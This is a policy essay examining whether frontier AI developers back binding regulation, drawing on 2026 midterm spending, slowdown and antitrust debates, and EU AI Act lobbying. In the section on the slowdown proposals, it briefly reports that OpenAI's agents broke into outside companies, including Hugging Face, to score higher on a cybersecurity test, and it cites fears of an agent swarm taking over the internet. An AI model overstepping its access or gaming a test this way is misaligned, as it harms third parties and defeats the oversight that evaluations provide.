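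For a comparison of developers, $15 million is the better figure for the pro-Bores side, because Larsen's money came from cryptocurrency, not from an AI developer. The $15 million came partly from Anthropic's staff and mostly from a non-profit whose other donors are unknown, so it isn't Anthropic's own spending either.

Leading the Future attacked Bores but not Lasher, though both supported the RAISE Act, so a wish to keep the Act's supporters out of Congress doesn't fully explain its choice. CNBC reports that the group objected in large part to Bores's push for a stricter version of the Act. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future would then be warning legislators that they will face an expensive campaign if they write AI rules without the industry's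 agreement, and Public First would be assuring them that they can count on help.

The attacks may have failed as a deterrent, since Bores thought they had raised AI's profile as an issue, and Lasher, who won, promised to pursue similar regulation. But Lasher had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg and observers expected him to win, so the result is poor evidence of how AI money affects elections.

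The race does show that Leading the Future's donors were willing to pay to discourage a legislator who wanted more regulation than the industry had agreed to. Public First's support for a legislator who wrote a strict bill is close to the earlier example of a costly signal. The signal is strongest for the Anthropic executives who gave their own money, and weaker for the company, which had taken no position on the stricter RAISE Act when the bill was on the governor's desk.

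### What happened in November

The midterms went badly for most of the Republicans that either network supported. Gage lists the notable results.

| Network | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Its candidates in safe seats, and Jared Moskowitz in Florida | Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First, Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | – |
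| Public First, Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) |

Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, will now sit in Congress.

Party affiliation explains these results better than the issue of AI does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and the Democrats Public First backed won, while the Republicans it backed mostly lost. Two other super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed a total of ten candidates, all of whom lost. Gage warns that most of the ten were Republicans running in a Democratic wave.

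Win rates are also misleading because they include races that the candidate was always likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates these races from the competitive ones. Crypto and AI super PACs were undefeated in the first kind, but in competitive races most of their money backed losers. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors took as a model, claimed a success rate of about 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races, or 56%.

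The same correction applies to Leading the Future's record in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it supported had won, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First had lost only one of 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores. In November, Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Graham, who lost. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) reports that only 44% of outside money from all interest groups in decided general-election races backed the winner, so donors outside AI often lost too.

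The totals also differ between trackers. Stan's $79 million comes from White's tracker. Gage uses the publication Transformer's tracker and gives $72.3 million as of 6 November, of which $27.9 million favoured the industry and $44.4 million favoured stricter rules. The $44.4 million includes spending by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, so it covers more than Anthropic's side.

Post-election reports were due at the FEC on 3 December. They should change the spending totals only slightly, because super PACs must report outside spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours during the last 20 days of a campaign, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*. They could reveal more about donors, since donations and transfers from the final weeks are reported later than the advertisements they paid for.

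### Advertisements that do not mention AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future ultimately paid for both advertisements. Public First's committees also used opposite messages about Trump in Texas, where they promoted the Republican De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred.

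These advertisements show what the networks thought would win votes. In June, one polling firm ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, so even a sincere campaigner for AI safety had a reason to talk about something else. The subject was harder to avoid by November, when 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

A group's choice of candidates is more informative than its advertisements. Leading the Future says it judges candidates by their commitment to a national framework for AI. But Vlasto's description of that framework as "broad, national, consistent" includes no duties for developers, penalties or enforcing authority. By the test set out earlier for federal proposals, a donor who pays for that framework is paying to limit state rules without saying what would replace them. Public First is more specific about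 transparency and safety standards, though Carson also accepts preemption if Congress passes a comprehensive law.

A candidate who wins after campaigning on opposing or supporting Trump has no mandate from voters on AI, but knows who paid for the advertisements. The money therefore mainly influences politicians, so it is useful to donors who want access as well as those who want a particular law.

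### Buying access or fighting a rival

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Money can hardly change the result there, so its main effect is to win goodwill from people who will hold office anyway. Some of the candidates the network helped did not share its views. Think Big, which is part of the network, endorsed Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat who has proposed new rules for AI in housing, employment and credit. Helping her makes more sense for a donor who wants a hearing from a likely winner than for one who cares only about stopping regulation.

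The donors may also believe that conflicting state laws would slow a technology that could do enormous good. They could believe this and still be buying access, and the belief is consistent with the campaign against Bores. It is less consistent with support for collective regulation, unless the donors also back a federal law with real duties, which they could do by supporting the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's spending can also be explained by commercial interest. White told NPR that the fight between the networks mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future would probably not exist if Anthropic had not first promoted state laws, and in its February announcement Anthropic presented its gift partly as a response to the other side's money. A company might spend $40 million just to stop a rival's allies from writing the rules.

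Where Public First spent its money is some evidence against that explanation. By late June it had supported candidates in 11 races, and according to Rogelberg, New York was the only place where it and Leading the Future had fought over the same seat. If the main purpose had been to defeat Leading the Future, the network would probably have opposed it in more races. But this evidence applies less directly to Anthropic, which did not choose the races and whose gifts came with a condition that kept them out of elections.

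In its July announcement, Anthropic also asked for more than it had in February. It said transparency was no longer enough and governments should be able to "slow or block" models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A company that only wanted to beat a rival in Washington had no need to ask for that power, which would apply to its own models too. But the draft bill Anthropic was circulating by September would have required the government to persuade a judge before using that power. The donations are therefore better evidence that Anthropic wants a binding law than of how strong a law it would accept.

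## Is a request to coordinate a slowdown support for regulation?

In September 2026 Anthropic called for limits on how fast the whole industry improves its models, which is the top rung of the ladder of positions. But it wanted developers to agree on some of those limits among themselves, and it asked the government for legal room to discuss them. A pact between companies could slow AI as much as a law would, but it would not be regulation. An observer can tell the two apart by asking who sets the limit, who checks it, whether it binds companies that did not sign, and who can punish a breach.

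### From a summer break-in to a September proposal

By June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Then a group of OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies, including the model-hosting site Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

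In July, employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI had begun to speed up the building of AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

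Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. He also proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and called on governments to require its rivals to do the same. Amodei called some of the coordination between companies "legally challenging".

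Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, and Hassabis linked the essay to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier.

Amodei and Altman took different positions on a legal exemption. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. His position could reflect urgency, or a preference for arrangements that OpenAI can leave.

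### Why rivals who agree to slow down may break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. If carmakers agreed to sell fewer cars, they could not defend themselves by showing that the roads had become safer. A judge might see a pact to stop developing and releasing models in much the same way.

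Safety could fail as a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might view a safety defence more favourably for AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. A developer's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal enforcement policy.

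The offence is agreeing to slow down, so a company that slows down on its own runs little legal risk. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but nothing holds the companies to the scheme. A formal agreement would bind them, but it would expose them to being condemned per se. Felstead considers it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, although one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause credible also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

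A law requiring a slowdown would remove most of this problem, because companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring. A developer that wants everyone to slow down can therefore ask Congress for such a law, and it needs no exemption to ask. The developer could argue that Congress may take too long, and in June Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent. That argument is most convincing from a company that asks for both the law and the exemption.

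### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX company that makes Grok. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

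The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They also cite OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If a court accepts this argument, companies will have a reason not to ask publicly whether safety cooperation is legal.

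The alleged harm is unusual because no price went up. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for ongoing improvements as well as today's model, so slower improvement is a hidden overcharge. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription would buy a service worth $30 to the subscriber under full competition, but buys one worth $27 under the pact. At the competitive ratio of price to value, the service should cost $18, so the overcharge is $2. With triple damages and 10 million subscribers, the companies would owe $60 million a month. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. The plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the effect on products has not appeared yet.

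None of the replies quoted in the complaint specifies a rate of progress, a date or a penalty. That vagueness should help the defendants argue that they never made an agreement, but it also makes the replies poor evidence that Altman, Musk or Hassabis would accept a particular limit. OpenAI's commitment to evaluators was more specific, but it concerned access rather than speed.

No defendant had answered the complaint by 3 October, and the court had not certified a class (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). Answers were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is on 23 December.

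### What would an exemption allow?

Two months before the lawsuit, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to give developers some protection. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents it as a way to share information about distillation attacks by foreign adversaries and about other security threats. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) describes its subject as sharing information about "frontier model risks".

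The bill would create an affirmative defence, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Somebody could still sue a company, which would then have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction, and the defence would not cover price-fixing, dividing up markets or similar core violations. The bill would help a developer warn its rivals about an attack, but it probably would not protect an agreement to release models more slowly, because such an agreement resembles a limit on output.

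AIP's bill tracker entry, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, records only the bill's introduction in the Senate on 23 July. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but by then she described it as something they had sought rather than won. Any exemption that Congress has not passed by early January will need a new bill.

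AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This goes well beyond the waiver for "safety conversations" that Amodei had requested in public, though the two requests may have come from different companies.

A broad exemption could change the companies' incentives. Courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement that breaks antitrust law, so a company that broke an illegal pact would have little to fear from the others. If the pact were legal, the companies could write penalties into it. In the first payoff table, a contractual penalty of 2 points would stop A and B from racing, just as the fine did. But the penalty would not apply to a third developer that refused to sign.

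### Room for safety or protection from rivals?

Just Security, a law and policy journal, published an argument that antitrust fears are a central reason developers do not collaborate on these risks or take enough time to vet new models. On this view, an antitrust exemption removes an obstacle to what the companies already know would be safer.

Others think existing law leaves enough room for developers to coordinate on safety. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. A Lawfare article suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and commenters have asked them in several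 submissions to protect AI safety work.

Guidance would probably be enough for shared research and common testing methods. It would help much less if companies agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. The claim that existing law suffices is therefore weakest for the kind of coordination that would slow AI most.

The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, but proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington offers better leadership. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. It also points out that Anthropic was winning the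 race and preparing to sell shares.

A slowdown can protect the leading company. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival and both companies halve their speed. The rival will need twelve months to reach the level Anthropic has today. But if the limit applies only to models more capable than any existing one, Anthropic must slow down while the rival catches up at full speed. A company that wanted only to preserve its lead should insist that the slowdown apply to every developer and reject a limit that applies only to the most capable models.

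Anthropic gave a reason to resist the second design in June, when it warned that a slowdown which let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe. The warning may be correct, since a careless company with the best model could do great harm, but a leader protecting its position would say the same thing. The warning would be easier to trust if an independent body, rather than Anthropic, decided which rivals were too careless to be allowed to catch up.

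Agreement from Anthropic's rivals is some evidence against the theory that the plan serves only Anthropic, because they had little reason to praise a plan that would keep them behind. But they may have expected to catch up under it, and a post on social media committed them to almost nothing.

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The plaintiffs treat this as evidence of a cartel. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same thing sincerely, because joint restraint benefits it only if no rival takes advantage.

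### The White House accord

The government offered the companies a voluntary route. On 1 July the Financial Times reported that the White House was in "advanced talks" with frontier developers about safety and security commitments, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The talks followed the June executive order on voluntary testing before release. On 29 September, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

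The accord is a set of promises, so a signatory that refused to admit evaluators would not owe a fine. Regulators can sometimes act when a company's public promises mislead its customers, but this power does not require any company to make a promise.

The government has other ways to pressure developers, such as the export controls it had used against Anthropic. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it after officials examined its capabilities. Fortune described these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. A developer could reasonably have signed the accord to avoid similar treatment. Such pressure is a poor substitute for a binding rule, because officials can apply it to one company and spare another.

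Another idea could have come closer to regulation. In July Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a watchdog for frontier models based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of a federal agency. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA. If membership of the AI version were voluntary, it would be little more than a trade association that sets rules for its members.

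### Five principles and a 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, in which he outlined legislation with five principles:

- Risk assessments: developers would have to assess the dangers of their models.
- Testing and auditing: developers would have to submit to tests and audits.
- Embedded evaluators: every developer would have to admit them, as Anthropic had promised to do in September.
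- Speed limits: the law would prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved.
- Pacing: the law would govern how fast the frontier as a whole advances.

The essay also changed how Amodei described coordination. In September he wrote that companies in democratic countries would coordinate to set standards and limits. In November he summarised the same step as governments and industry working together to govern the pace. That may be only a looser summary, but it would be more reassuring to a reader worried about a private cartel.

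He wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards, and he opposed any weakening of liability. He wrote that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. This position is stricter than Anthropic's leaked draft bill and conflicts with the Illinois liability bill that OpenAI had backed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about state law and liability but criticises the strategy behind Amodei's essay. Amodei believes in a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes its competitors to copy its precautions. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which induces others to race, while its own precautions remain badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but replies that the leader has more power to raise other companies' standards.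 He admits that a company in second place can also raise them to some extent.

Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His essay's section on China backs three of the chip and export control bills listed in Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying report. Support for those bills shows little about the limits Anthropic would accept on itself.

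Anthropic also took some voluntary steps towards the five principles. One is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, which leaves time to find faults in the model before it helps build the next one.

Suppose Anthropic builds a new model every 90 days. Its current model doubles researchers' unaided speed, and the new one triples it. If researchers used the new model for all 90 days, they would do the equivalent of 270 days of unaided research. With the wait, they use the old model for the first 14 days and the new one for the other 76, which gives 14 × 2 + 76 × 3 = 256 days, about 5% less. If the new model made them ten times as fast, the loss would be about 12%. The wait therefore slows research modestly today, and would slow it more if AI began to accelerate research dramatically. Its effect depends on what Anthropic counts as a new frontier model and as AI research.

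As evidence, the wait has two advantages over most of what developers said in September: it is specific, and Anthropic adopted it before its rivals had agreed to do the same. But Anthropic can drop it, and Amodei says only that he hopes to formalise such steps over time. A company that wanted to forestall a speed limit might also offer a short wait of its own choosing.

### Four questions for each proposal

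The table applies the four questions to the arrangements that developers and politicians have proposed.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit? | Who checks it? | Does it bind companies that did not sign? | Who can punish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic, and any evaluators it admits | No | Nobody |
| A pact between developers under a broad exemption | The signatories | An auditor they choose | No | The other signatories, under their contract |
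| Banks–Schiff bill | Nobody, since it only permits cooperation | Courts, if someone sues | No | Courts, if companies go beyond security |
| White House accord | The White House and the signatories | Evaluators, where companies admit them | No | Nobody under the accord |
| Watchdog modelled on FINRA | An industry body under government supervision | The same body | Only if the law makes membership compulsory | The body, with the government behind it |
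| Amodei's five principles as a statute | Congress | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Yes | The authority that Congress names |

Only the statute or a watchdog with compulsory membership would bind all developers, so a request for an antitrust exemption is not by itself support for regulation. It is still some evidence that a developer doesn't simply prefer an open race, since one that did would have no reason to want permission to slow down. But the request doesn't show whether the developer wants a law or wants the industry to govern itself.

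Anthropic has asked for both permission to coordinate and regulation. It requested the waiver in September and outlined a law with speed limits in November, after the lawsuit and weeks of criticism of its draft bill. OpenAI has agreed that the industry should slow down and welcomed federal safety requirements in general terms, but it has begun working with its rivals without waiting for those requirements. Altman has not proposed a list of duties comparable to Amodei's, so his support for pacing is compatible with a purely voluntary arrangement. Musk's and Hassabis's replies commit their companies to less.

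The lawsuit does not accuse Meta or Microsoft of joining the alleged agreement. If the four defendants did make a private pact, Meta could keep racing while they held back, and collect the highest payoff in the table. The more seriously the four take the dangers they describe, the more reason they have to want a law that also covers Meta.

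## Do the same companies take the same positions in Europe?

The European Union's AI Act already covers Meta, the other five developers and any foreign rival that offers its models there. A company that sincerely wants binding rules in the United States shouldn't be trying to weaken the Act, so how it responds to the Act is a useful check on its American record.

### A law that can already take a model off the market

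The Act mostly regulates AI by its use. *Summary* (Villegas Bravo, 2024) describes three categories: prohibited systems, high-risk systems (which must have safeguards), and systems with little or no risk. General-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, have their own rules. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document new models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

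The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Because the Commission can remove a model, the Act is on the fifth rung of the ladder of positions, above every American state law. But the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

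### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft Act. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* after a freedom of information request. Legislators were then considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, which would have imposed strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. OpenAI objected that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk "by itself".

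| OpenAI's request | What the final Act did |
|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems from the high-risk rules if the provider bans high-risk uses, checks for misuse and acts on it | Gave general-purpose models separate duties |
| Drop an amendment that would make a system high-risk if its text could pass for human writing | Left it out and relied on labelling duties |
| Let providers make safety updates without a new assessment | Exempted only changes planned in the original assessment |
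| Exclude minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting exam questions | Exempted systems that do not materially influence decisions |

OpenAI had a good argument for the first request. The draft exempted a provider that banned high-risk uses, but withdrew the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Suppose two providers ban medical uses. One investigates and finds that 1% of its customers break the ban, while the other never checks. Only the first has found a reason to expect misuse, so it would have lost the exemption for being careful. OpenAI's wording would have exempted only providers that investigated and responded.

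That counter-proposal would have fixed a real fault and kept a duty, which is compatible with support for regulation. But OpenAI said it already did what the proposal would have required, and it would have avoided much heavier requirements. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that the paper amounted to "trust us to self-regulate".

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said OpenAI got what it asked for, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied along the same lines. The American government argued in October 2022 that risk-management duties would be very burdensome for general-purpose providers, which may not know how customers use their systems, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). This argument applied poorly to OpenAI, whose own paper described how it reviewed customers and detected abuse.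 ChatGPT's sudden popularity also forced legislators to reconsider general-purpose AI in 2023, so nobody can attribute the final text to one company's paper.

Perrigo contrasted the paper with OpenAI's public calls for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for the most powerful AI systems. But a company could want licences for systems far more powerful than GPT-3 without wanting the law to treat GPT-3 as high-risk. In the paper, OpenAI also supported a fast procedure for adding newly discovered dangerous uses to the high-risk list.

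OpenAI's conduct later that month is harder to reconcile with its testimony. Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI could also have proposed licensing while the EU was writing the law. The 2022 paper did not propose it, and a Commission source said of a meeting in June 2022 that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". OpenAI later supported separate rules for the models underlying systems like ChatGPT, according to its spokesperson. Overall, it was much more specific with the EU about the duties it wanted to avoid than about those it would accept.

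### Who signed the Code of Practice?

The Act's duties on general-purpose models are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission published a code on how to meet them. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Under it, developers should write a risk framework, report on each model and bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none.

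Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign. Those that don't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. OpenAI helped develop it, and OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) presents it as an example of "workable rules". Before Microsoft signed, its president, Brad Smith, said the company wanted to be supportive and welcomed the regulator's direct engagement with industry. Google warned when it signed that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe, particularly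 if they departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Any developer that trains on other people's work has a commercial reason to dislike copyright rules. Still, a company that opposed safety regulation would hardly have chosen that chapter as the one to sign.

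Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He might be right about some provisions, but Meta's rivals were given the same text and signed.

Meta's refusal to sign is better evidence of a company's views on collective regulation than the other companies' signatures. Suppose that 95% of supporters of collective regulation would sign, and so would 80% of non-supporters, because signing makes it easier to comply with rules that apply to them anyway. Using the earlier calculation, a signature raises the estimated probability that a company is a supporter from 30% to only 34%, while a refusal lowers it to about 10%. These percentages are invented, but the asymmetry is real, because Meta accepted closer scrutiny to stay out. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American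 companies to sign. If that accusation was right, the signatures are even weaker evidence of what the companies wanted.

### The campaign to delay the Act

In September 2024 a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, criticised the EU's rules on AI and data protection. Less than two weeks later Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI". At least a third of the letter's signatories worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) by LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns against corporate influence. In February 2025 Kaplan said that Meta would ask for Trump's help when it felt that EU rules discriminated against it.

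In November 2025, the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. LobbyControl reports that 114 companies and nine civil society groups attended the Commission's workshops on the package. It also found that the proposal closely matched the demands of large technology companies and their trade associations, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Google and Meta belong to that association, but as in California, their membership doesn't show that either company directed its lobbying.

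In a paper for Ireland's presidency of the EU Council, Meta wrote that the omnibus "falls significantly short" and called for a pause in implementing forthcoming digital laws. This is the clearest evidence that any of the six companies asked the EU to relax its rules after the Act had passed.

The part of the omnibus that amends the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and border control until December 2027, and those for AI in products such as lifts and toys until August 2028. The Commission had also proposed a delay until February 2027 for the rules on watermarks, which help people identify AI-generated content. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that legislators allowed a delay only until 2 December 2026 in the final text.

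The main delays did not cover the duties on frontier models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission began enforcing those duties on schedule and that the omnibus gave its AI Office a wider enforcement role. So a company could have supported the delays while accepting binding rules on its most capable models. Delaying the high-risk rules mainly helps businesses that use AI to make decisions about people, although developers also benefit if those businesses buy more AI. Meta's request for a general pause and an overhaul went much further than these delays.

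### What the EU's lobbying records add

American filings show how much a company spent and which subjects it lobbied on, but not its position, which EU records can show. For example, the official record of a June 2022 meeting between OpenAI staff and Commission officials notes OpenAI's concern that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. Perrigo had to request that record. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission has since extended the duty to publish minutes of lobbying meetings from 400 senior officials to about 1,500.

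These officials may meet only lobbyists listed on the Transparency Register, where organisations declare their interests and lobbying budgets. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026) reports that the rules helped bring 4,112 new organisations onto the register in 2025. An outsider can now find out which company met which official, when, and at least roughly what they discussed.

The European Parliament has looser rules. Its members must publish their meetings, but they may meet unregistered lobbyists. Only slightly more than half consistently use an organisation's official name, so a search for "OpenAI" could miss meetings recorded under another name.

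The register's spending figures are also less reliable than American ones. Companies declare a yearly budget, not quarterly spending. Daniel Freund (2026), a German member of the European Parliament, points out that registration is not legally compulsory and there are no effective sanctions. LobbyControl also found at least 16 organisations whose declared spending of €1 million or more seemed implausibly high.

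*Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, published by Digital Watch, puts the whole technology industry's lobbying spending at €151 million a year in 2025. LobbyControl's total of €73 million for 2026 covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each, so the lower figure does not mean that spending halved.

Microsoft declares €7 million in Brussels, which is about $8.2 million at the exchange rate in TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). That is almost as much as the $9.36 million it reported in Washington for 2025. Meta declares more than €10 million in Brussels, or at least $11.7 million, against $26.29 million in Washington. Like the American totals, these budgets cover far more than AI safety.

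### Which companies were consistent?

The table compares the European and American records. The budgets are LobbyControl's, from May 2026, and a dash means the sources named above give no figure.

| Developer | Code of Practice | EU lobbying budget | Consistent with its American record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | – | Yes, but on thin European evidence |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | – | Yes: it resisted new rules, then accepted the settled ones |
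| Google | Signed in full, with objections | Total not given, up €1 million in a year | Partly: it has endorsed no state safety bill before the outcome was clear |
| Microsoft | Signed in full | €7 million | Partly, for the same reason as Google |
| Meta | Refused | Over €10 million | Yes: it opposed demanding rules in both places |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | – | Yes: Musk also supported SB 1047 |

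Meta has one of the most consistent records of the six, but only because it has objected to demanding rules in both the United States and Europe, so its consistency doesn't show support for regulation. Anthropic's record fits its public position, but its signature on the code doesn't show whether it accepts the Commission's power to restrict a model, which applies to every developer whether or not it signed. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have required the American government to persuade a judge before restricting a model.

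### Do companies accept a rule only because they must comply anyway?

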